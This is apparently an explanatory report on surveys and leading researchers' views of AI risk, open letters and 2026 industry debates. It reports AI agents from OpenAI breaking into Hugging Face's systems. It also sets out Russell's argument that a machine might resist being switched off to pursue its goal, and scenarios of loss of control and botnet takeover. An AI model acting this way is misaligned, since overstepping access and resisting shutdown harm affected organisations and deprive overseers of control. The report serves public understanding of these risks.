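The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and left a blank space. Three researchers in a hundred named existential risk, about 110 of the 3,718 who wrote something. These are some of the categories into which the team sorted the answers:

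| Biggest worry, in respondents' own words | Share |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse through error or in the wrong setting | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| The public misunderstanding AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

The use of data without consent was among the top three worries when it was on a list, but only 4% of respondents raised privacy unprompted. Some who worried about data may have written about copyright, which could fall into another category. Still, the difference suggests that many people ticked the item because they agreed it was a problem, even though something else troubled them more.

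An open question avoids suggesting answers, but the categories used to sort the replies affect the ranking. The team used 51 codes and allowed up to three for each answer. It counted "alignment and control" separately from existential risk, though many people who worry about one worry about the other. Combining the two would move loss of control up from near the bottom to at most 7%, about the same as jobs. It would still be far behind misuse, since malicious use, misuse and misinformation together would come to as much as 29%.

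O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term risks. They also criticize AI Impacts, an organization with an interest in existential risk, for asking researchers to estimate the probability of extinction, which they say excludes other ways of thinking about danger. This criticism fits the extinction questions better than the eleven scenarios, where AI Impacts' respondents also rated false information highest, far above AI with the wrong goals.

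The two surveys can therefore both be right. As Portfolio notes, a person can see a substantial chance of disaster but worry more about other problems day to day. A homeowner might insure her house against a small chance of fire but name the mortgage as her biggest worry. The 3% is a poor measure of how many researchers take extinction seriously, and the 51% who gave it at least a 10% chance is a poor measure of how many put it first.

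In October 2026 Cybernews used a format in between, asking respondents to choose the greatest risk of the next ten years. Human misuse, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, was the choice of 37.9%. Another 28.2% chose structural effects, including concentrated power, economic disruption and weakened institutions, and 20.4% chose misalignment, or AI pursuing unintended goals. These options were very broad. Misuse covers at least three of the dangers in the AI Impacts list, so its lead might have been smaller if Cybernews had listed each separately.

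Of the same respondents, 63.7% found a major risk from self-improving AI plausible, so at least 43% of all respondents must have held that view but chosen something other than misalignment as the greatest risk. Some may have been thinking of people misusing such a system. Others presumably thought the danger was real but smaller than some other risk.

Even excluding that plausibility question, the share of researchers who appear worried about catastrophe or loss of control ranges from 3% to 51% across the surveys. The table includes one older result, from the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey. It asked 327 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, whether they agreed with a series of statements and how they thought their colleagues would answer.

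| Form of the question | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write down your biggest worry | University College London, 2024 | 3% existential risk, 4% alignment and control |
| Choose the greatest risk from a short list | Cybernews, 2026 | 20.4% misalignment |
| Agree or disagree that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war | NLP Community Metasurvey, 2022 | 36% agree |
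| Rate how much concern a scenario deserves | AI Impacts, 2024 | 43% and 46% substantial or extreme |
| Give a probability of extinction or disempowerment | AI Impacts, 2024 | 51% give at least 10% |

The surveys also differ in whom they asked and when, so the format can't account for the whole range. But the pattern makes sense, because concerns have to compete for first place only in the top two rows. Those rows are the most useful for judging what researchers would deal with first, while the last row is more useful for deciding whether the danger deserves any attention at all.

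A fixed list can also leave out a subject entirely, and few surveys of AI's dangers ask whether the systems themselves might be harmed. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers about this in 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be them, would exist by 2034, and a 70% chance by 2100. Most agreed that developers should already be putting safeguards in place against the risks from such systems, but they were divided over whether anyone should create them and what protection the systems should receive. Many researchers therefore take the question seriously when asked, though it isn't among the main worries they volunteer.

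### What researchers want done

Most researchers want more work on safety. In 2016, 49% of AI Impacts' respondents said society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it did then. That share rose to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. In 2023, 34% wanted it to have a much higher priority and only 8% wanted it to have a lower one.

These answers don't show that researchers want money spent on preventing extinction in particular. AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, and its examples included making systems easier to interpret and studying policy. In 2023 it tested whether adding an example about bias to half of the questionnaires would change the answers, and found that it didn't.

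Researchers show less support for safety work when they have to compare it with other research. AI Impacts presented respondents with an argument by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in AI, and 57% thought it harder than other AI problems. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other AI problems, and 30% thought it less valuable. Some may have believed that nobody could make progress until such systems existed.

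When AAAI asked respondents in 2025 to choose between two broad aims, 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. Researchers in the first group may have feared extinction, cared about discrimination, or considered AGI a distraction.

The Delphi experts assigned the most responsibility for addressing these concerns to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. In an earlier survey, conducted in 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned 524 researchers who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conference the year before. They had high trust in international and scientific organizations to steer AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries,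 Chinese technology companies and Facebook. They overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military work, such as logistics.

That survey took place three years before ChatGPT, when several companies now central to the debate were small or did not exist. Its respondents gave an extremely bad outcome from HLMI a median probability of 2%, lower than the 5% that AI Impacts' respondents gave in every round from 2016 to 2023.

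Views on regulation can depend on where a researcher works. In the University College London survey, 25% of people in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public (Tech Brew, 2025). Academics were closer to the public, and were more likely than the public to say that companies should need explicit permission from the original creators.

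Researchers disagree much more about how fast AI should develop than about safety research. In 2023 AI Impacts asked them what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Slower progress was the choice of 35%, while 27% chose the current speed and 38% something faster. In December 2024 the shares were 34%, 29% and 34%, and the share that wanted much slower progress had risen from 5% to 9%. There was no majority for slowing down, even though the median estimate of extinction risk was 10%. Some respondents may have expected faster progress to save lives, or thought safety work would keep up.

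The balance may have shifted by October 2026. In the Cybernews poll, 39.2% said the development of frontier AI should slow down and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, for a total of 54.9%, while 25.5% would keep the present pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) appears to report the same result as more than half favoring "slowing or stopping" frontier development, but "stopping" makes the temporary pause sound permanent.

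The increase from 34% is large. Even at the lower end of the usual margin of error for a random sample of this size, about 45% would favor slowing or pausing. But the Cybernews sample wasn't random, and the question was different. AI Impacts asked which speed for all AI projects would make respondents most hopeful, whereas Cybernews asked what should happen to the most advanced systems. A researcher could want those few systems to slow down and everything else to speed up. Cybernews also ran its poll within three months of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face and less than a month after Dario Amodei called for slower progress, so the answers may partly reflect that autumn's news.

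## What leading researchers say should come first

Researchers who have argued publicly about which AI concerns should come first take roughly four positions. Some say the most important problem is keeping control of machines smarter than people. Others worry more about who will control those machines. A third group is more concerned about people AI already harms, for example through biased hiring software. A smaller group expects AI to be a normal technology that ordinary laws and safety practices can handle. Several well-known researchers hold more than one of these views.

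### Keeping control of the machines

Stuart Russell thinks a machine could resist its owners without malice or a survival instinct. A robot can't fetch coffee once somebody has switched it off, so protecting its switch helps it fetch the coffee. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave.

He and three colleagues at Berkeley worked out part of the idea in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person knows U and blocks the action whenever U is negative, asking first is worth E[max(U, 0)], and

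E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Asking first is worth 6, because the person stops the action in the bad cases. The robot therefore does better by leaving people in charge of the switch. This advantage disappears if the robot is certain what the action is worth, and asking can be worse than acting if the person often misjudges.

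Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a system that has learned all it can about people's wishes has no further reason to defer to them, even if what it learned is wrong. He also doubts that developers can choose a system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its behavior scores well, and the result may pursue something that happened to coincide with good scores. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that engineers could not learn from a failure with superintelligence, because nobody would survive it. They want an international ban on building superintelligence.

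The attack on Hugging Face supports the premise that AI systems can pursue aims their developers never gave them. It doesn't test the claim about having only one try, because Yudkowsky's argument is about a system strong enough to stop its developers from studying what went wrong. OpenAI's agents were too weak to do that, so the company could study what went wrong.

Geoffrey Hinton worries for a simpler reason. He knows of very few cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and he points out that copies of a digital model can share what each one learns. On 9 September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). But in his speech at the Nobel banquet in December 2024, he discussed surveillance, phishing, engineered viruses and autonomous weapons before he turned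 to machines more intelligent than people. He said these first four risks needed urgent attention from governments.

Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI that doesn't pursue goals of its own. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop what he calls "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but not act. It could also check other AI systems' proposed actions and block dangerous ones. This would help only if the companies that sell those systems agreed to use it.

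### Misuse and concentrated power

Bengio doesn't think obedient machines would be enough. In the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023, he warned that whoever controlled a superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else. Better alignment could make this danger worse, since a reliably obedient system would be more useful to a tyrant. Bengio proposed an international network of nonprofit laboratories to work on defenses, so that no single company or country would control them.

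In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) discussed systems that "go rogue" before he discussed human misuse (SiliconANGLE, 2026), although that order may not reflect their importance. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four technologies that he thinks autocracies could use against their citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to one person over years, and AI that gives strategic advice.

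Amodei argues, in a passage that the health writer Magee quotes, that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. He says automated soldiers and censors would remove that limit. He recommends that democracies use AI for defense in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", and he worries about too few "fingers on the button".

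His critics doubt that Anthropic is well placed to draw this line. According to The Decoder, some cite its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps US immigration officers track migrants. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* criticizes Amodei for treating the commercial race as a force of nature when leaders like him choose to take part in it. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, says Amodei caricatures people who are more worried than he is. Amodei's essay warned against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way.

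Measures to prevent loss of control can concentrate power further. If governments let only a few well-guarded companies build the strongest models, those models will be harder for terrorists to steal, but the companies will become more powerful. Anyone who fears both has to decide how much of one danger to accept to reduce the other, and a list of their concerns doesn't show what they would choose.

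### Harms that already exist

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell became known for *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper they wrote with Angelina McMillan-Major. The paper warned that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from their training text, and produce fluent sentences that readers mistake for evidence of understanding. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Gebru and Mitchell jointly led Google's research on AI ethics before Gebru lost her job there in a dispute over the paper. Gebru now runs an independent research institute.

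These researchers rank present harms first partly because they come sooner. They also argue that the damage results from decisions by particular companies, such as whose writing to take without permission and how little to pay the workers who label data. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds makes the machine look responsible for what its owners did. A respondent to Severin Field's survey of AI experts said more bluntly that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

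Gebru also objects to AGI on engineering grounds. In a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, she argued that nobody can test a system properly unless they know what it is for. Engineers can check a translation program against the languages it is meant to handle, but they can't write a complete test for a machine that is supposed to do any task. She would rather developers built narrow tools for stated purposes.

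The results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with Bender's view that language models only string together plausible text. They count much less against the argument about responsibility, because the same companies can do more damage with a more capable system.

Mitchell has reached a conclusion close to Bengio's with a different argument. In February 2025, she and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because the risk to people rises as they hand over more control. This argument doesn't depend on AGI or superintelligence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

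Some researchers from outside the wealthy countries think both sides of this debate overlook them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither warnings of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms properly describes what AI could do to people in the global South. The paper cites Kenya, where misinformation campaigns were a problem before large language models existed.

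### A normal technology, and the case for openness

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and with people in charge. They treat inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products as separate steps, and expect adoption to be slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They also doubt that intelligence alone gives a machine power, because a company decides what its system can access and can monitor it or shut it off.

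Narayanan and Kapoor approach misuse differently from most safety researchers. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so training it to refuse harmful requests offers limited protection. Email filters and bank checks have more context and can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to strengthen these defenses. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, since that would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those companies' security.

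The attack on Hugging Face challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which assumes that companies can limit what their systems reach. One of the leading developers failed to do so. According to investigators' findings reported by SMARTmania, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined in the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that weak isolation is an ordinary security failure that standard measures can fix. Their case for slow change is also weakest for AI research, because the laboratories that build new tools can start using them immediately.

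Yann LeCun shares their dislike of restrictions, but for a different reason. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and thinks a handful of American companies should not control that information. He wants developers to publish models openly so that others can adapt them to their own languages and values. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would shut out open competitors. He also rejects the idea that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, and expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines.

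Bengio and Hinton reply that nobody can recall a model once it is public, and that anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. The case for openness depends largely on what the model can do, and is weaker for a model that can help design a virus than for one that writes poor essays. LeCun, Bengio and Amodei all fear concentrated power, but LeCun would release the strongest models, Bengio would put more of the work under public control, and Amodei would keep building them at Anthropic under tighter rules.

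### What the open letters asked for

Journalists often sort researchers into camps by the open letters they signed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, organized the letters of March 2023 and October 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement of May 2023. The letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", came from people who work in the AI industry.

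| Date | What signatories asked for | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Bengio, Russell, Musk, Marcus and more than 30,000 others |
| May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and hundreds of others |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Russell and many people outside AI |
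| July 2026 | A slowdown in AI development | Hundreds of AI company employees |

None of these letters required signatories to rank the dangers. The 2023 statement, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), says reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". A researcher could agree and still think discrimination deserves more money this year. The pause letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, so its signatories may have been concerned about any of these.

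A missing signature is just as hard to interpret. Yudkowsky declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. Hinton didn't sign it because he doubted that a pause was possible while China kept working on AI, but two months later he signed the statement on extinction. The pause letter cites a paper by Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and McMillan-Major in its first footnote, and the four published a reply. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on AI-generated content, but objected that it neglected the people AI was already harming.

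Signing a statement takes little effort and commits nobody to anything. Musk signed the call for a pause and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. Amodei signed the extinction statement, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains that he thought in 2023 that a pause "made little sense". Agreement also varies widely between groups. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the extinction statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

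The July 2026 letter is somewhat better evidence of strong feeling, because its signatories were criticizing the business that pays them. Hundreds signed, according to Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*, but the leading companies employ thousands of people, and those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been indifferent or been cautious about their careers.

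### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives expressed more fear in private than in public. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon thought Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory.

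Several researchers at AI companies publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Anna Wang said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, said some developers feared extinction within "the next few years", according to The Daily Beast's *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI declined to give a probability but called the pace "frankly terrifying".

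Some reports conflated these claims. The Daily Beast wrote that three Anthropic researchers had warned AI could wipe out humanity by 2030, but Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036. A 10% risk spread evenly over the decade would amount to about 4% by the end of 2030. Coxon said only that extinction "could" happen by then. The replies came from people who chose to answer a widely shared post, so they don't show how common the belief is inside the companies.

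VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, point out that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, had given a similar warning only days earlier, when they spoke of a frightening new phase. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term. Alex Turner also said Coxon was right, though according to Down To Earth he had left Google DeepMind in June over a different concern, the company's decision to permit "killer drones".

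Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

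His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside each company with almost the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked.

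The other two steps depend on other people. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would require an antitrust exemption. Governments would then negotiate with authoritarian states, perhaps over a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compared to the treaties that capped nuclear missiles. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

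Altman replied in a post the same day: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He promised OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support.

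Coxon and Amodei describe the danger in almost the same way but disagree about what a company should do alone, according to Infobae's comparison of the two. Anthropic agreed to let others monitor it, which does not commit it to slowing down. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could simply stop. Amodei argues that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But Alberto thinks two American companies dominate the frontier and China is too far behind to catch up soon. If he is right, an agreement between those two companies could slow progress considerably before any treaty existed.

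In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's role in the plan. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change companies' incentives. But Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public, and he doesn't think such a company should help set the pace for everyone else.

Amodei answered part of this criticism in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a managed pace for the most advanced AI. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. Mowshowitz supports most of the proposals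 but says the evaluators have not received the full access Amodei promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He also asks whether Amodei would accept a pause that included China, which the essay does not say.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, recorded interviews with 22 current and former AI lab employees and has published 12 of them. Irving compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more, which he called ridiculously high. He said he stays because he believes his work reduces the risk. When the interviewer raised the suspicion that such warnings are marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to distrust her because the lab pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*.

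Palisade acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative because it found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety staff are overrepresented. One of the 12, Jeffrey Ladish, founded Palisade and is the only one who worked at Anthropic. The interviews help explain how worried insiders reason, but they can't be used to estimate how many insiders are worried. Nanda's figure is not unusual, though. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median published researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power at 10%. Punto Informatico notes that the interviewees agree on the danger but not on a remedy.

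### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often complain that warnings like these draw attention away from problems AI already causes. In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports a similar worry from an expert who said that stories about AGI are vivid and easy to tell, but that this doesn't make AGI the greatest risk.

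The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from problems such as biased software can be about ordinary people, who might stop caring about those problems, or about legislators, funders and journalists, who have limited time and money. The best experimental evidence is about ordinary people.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than about extinction. Reading about catastrophe made them more worried about it without reducing their worry about present harms.

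This is good evidence against the simple version of the complaint. However, participants rated their concern about each danger separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another, but a parliament that spends a week on superintelligence can't spend that week on hiring software. The experiments also tested just a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect.

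*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says, in its review of the evidence, that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Neither work measures how much institutions have shifted their attention. A direct test would compare research budgets and parliamentary hearings before and after a large wave of extinction warnings.

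A House of Lords committee said fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, though it did not rule out catastrophe. This shows that legislators can hear warnings about existential risk without changing their priorities, but one committee is little evidence about governments in general.

The philosopher Huw Price argued in *Big bang, low bar*, his reply to *Nature*, that the larger a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before people should take it seriously. This is a good reason to study extinction, but it isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget. A small grant might do more good against fraud than against superintelligence, even if superintelligence is the greater danger, because people know how to fight fraud.

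Other critics are more concerned with who benefits. According to work reviewed in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, dramatic stories about AI can hide political motives. The article on the Global Digital Compact argues that fear of extinction in rich countries encourages investment in the digital economy at poorer countries' expense. These claims could be true even if nobody has been distracted. They also don't show how likely extinction is, since a warning can be correct even if someone profits from it.

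### How far dates explain priorities

Many prominent researchers don't fit the intuitive pattern, in which people who expect AGI soon worry about extinction and people who expect it late worry about current harms. Among those who do fit, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence within a few years and fears that nobody would control it, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change and want ordinary regulation.

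LeCun and Hinton have both said that AI might match or surpass people within about a decade. LeCun wants open models and dismisses the danger of extinction, whereas Hinton has signed a call to ban superintelligence. They disagree mainly about whether engineers could control such a machine.

Gary Marcus bet against AI reaching a demanding standard by the end of 2027, yet he signed the pause letter. He worries that AI systems can do serious damage because they are unreliable. Yudkowsky puts loss of control first but gives no firm date, because he thinks the outcome is much easier to predict than the year. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Andrew Critch and David Krueger, 2020) argues that AI could threaten human survival without ever reaching human level, so even someone who thinks AGI is impossible could put the risk of extinction first.

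A late date doesn't necessarily justify waiting. In 2014 Stuart Russell and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, imagined a superior alien civilization sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would wait for the ships to appear before preparing. If making advanced AI safe takes 20 years of research, someone who expects AGI in 2045 has to begin now. Setting priorities therefore requires estimating how long preparation will take as well as when AGI will arrive, but researchers publish estimates of preparation time much less often.

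Amodei's policy recommendations changed during 2026, although his predicted dates changed little. In January he recommended only limited rules until there was stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By September he wanted to slow the whole industry. Of his two reasons, only faster progress concerns timing; the other is how AI agents behaved in July.

Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He says today's models are a "gold mine" for this research, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But the pause proposed in the 2023 letter that Bengio and Russell signed was also meant to allow time to write safety standards and set up regulators, and governments could have started on that without stronger models.

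## How European and American views of AGI differ

The contrast commentators often draw between an America that races toward AGI and a Europe that wants to regulate it fits governments and some companies better than it fits researchers. Few surveys report results for the two continents separately. In the only one that gives dates for researchers educated in Europe, they predicted an earlier date for machines being able to do every job than researchers educated in North America did.

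### Dates

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) sorted answers to the first AI Impacts survey by where respondents had studied as undergraduates. The largest gap was between Asia and North America. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years. The paper gives no HLMI figure for Europe, but it does give European estimates for particular jobs and for full automation of labor.

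| Years from 2016 to a 50% chance | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | Not stated | 74 | 30 |
| Every occupation (full automation) | 131 | 169 | 104 |
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |

Europeans expected full automation to arrive 38 years earlier than North Americans did, and the automation of AI research 44 years earlier. But they expected machines to take slightly longer to match truck drivers and surgeons.

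A regression in the same paper allows a rough estimate of the European date for HLMI. It predicts the logarithm of each person's wait until a 50% chance of HLMI, using their region, seniority, citations, gender and the question wording they saw. Relative to Asia, the coefficient is 0.52 for Europe and 1.05 for North America, so a European's wait was about e<sup>0.52</sup> ≈ 1.7 times as long as that of a comparable respondent from Asia, and a North American's was about e<sup>1.05</sup> ≈ 2.9 times as long. Scaling up the Asian figure of 30 years puts the European date at about 2066, and scaling down the North American figure of 74 years puts it at about 2060, both decades earlier than the North American date of 2090.

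These comparisons are based on few respondents. In 2016 the survey collected 259 answers on HLMI and only 97 on full automation. About 27% of all respondents had studied in Europe and 25% in North America, so the 38-year gap on full automation probably comes from about 26 Europeans and 25 North Americans. Forecasts that far away also move by decades when a few people change their answers. The HLMI regression is better evidence, but its 95% range for the European wait is still wide, from 1.1 to 2.6 times the Asian wait.

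In the much larger 2023 survey, 499 people educated in Europe and 414 educated in North America answered on HLMI. Grace and colleagues plotted a curve for each region but stated no year for Europe. They reported only that people educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. Respondents educated in Asia also gave significantly earlier dates than those educated in North America in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023. AI Impacts' overview of the 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has no regional figures. Nobody has therefore published a European date for HLMI based on answers given after ChatGPT appeared, although somebody could calculate one from the anonymized 2023 answers, which are public.

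Place of study is also an imperfect measure of what people usually mean by a European view. It counts a French researcher at a California company as European, and an American professor in Zurich as North American. Many of the respondents educated in Asia were studying or working elsewhere by 2016. Some of them worked in the same places as their North American colleagues, so the gap between the two groups can't be due only to what they saw at work.

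As part of an older poll, Müller and Bostrom questioned members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence in 2012 and 2013, and 26 replied. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level machines was 2050, the same as for a group of the most cited authors in the field. The Greek respondents were less certain, giving a 10% chance by 2020 and a 90% chance only by 2093, compared with 2024 and 2070 for the most cited authors. Twenty-six people from one country can't represent Europe, but their median date gives no sign of a distinct European skepticism.

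The most detailed European policy study, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), gives dates that would not be unusual in the United States. It was written for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. In its summary, the Centre says AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. The safety leaders polled in February 2026 and the Metaculus forecasters of that month both had a central date of 2033, within this range. The report defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. This is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter but clearly excludes physical labor.

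### Whether AGI is worth aiming for

European and American company leaders differ more about whether to pursue AGI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all said they want to build AGI or superintelligence. Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral AI, Europe's best-known developer of language models, rejects the idea. He told *The New York Times* in April 2024 that "the whole A.G.I. rhetoric is about creating God" and that, as a strong atheist, he didn't believe in AGI. He was more concerned that American models would shape how people elsewhere understand the world, because French and American values differ. In June 2025 he told *The Times* of London that he worried less about AI outsmarting people than about people becoming lazy and losing skills.

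Mensch has commercial reasons to say this, just as American leaders have reasons to predict AGI soon. Mistral sells models that companies and governments can run on their own computers, and it can't match the spending of the largest American laboratories. If customers believed that the first company to build AGI would make every other model worthless, few would sign a long contract with a smaller rival. These incentives are a reason to be cautious about both sides' opinions, but they aren't evidence that either side is wrong.

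Sepp Hochreiter, a professor in Linz, Austria, invented the long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network, with Jürgen Schmidhuber in the 1990s. It was a leading method in language processing until the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, began to replace it after 2017. Hochreiter has described large language models as a technology for storing and retrieving human knowledge, which he doesn't consider intelligence. His view is close to that of LeCun, whose objections also concern what these models can learn from text. Hochreiter has developed a new version of the LSTM and helped found NXAI, a company that applies it in industry and robotics.

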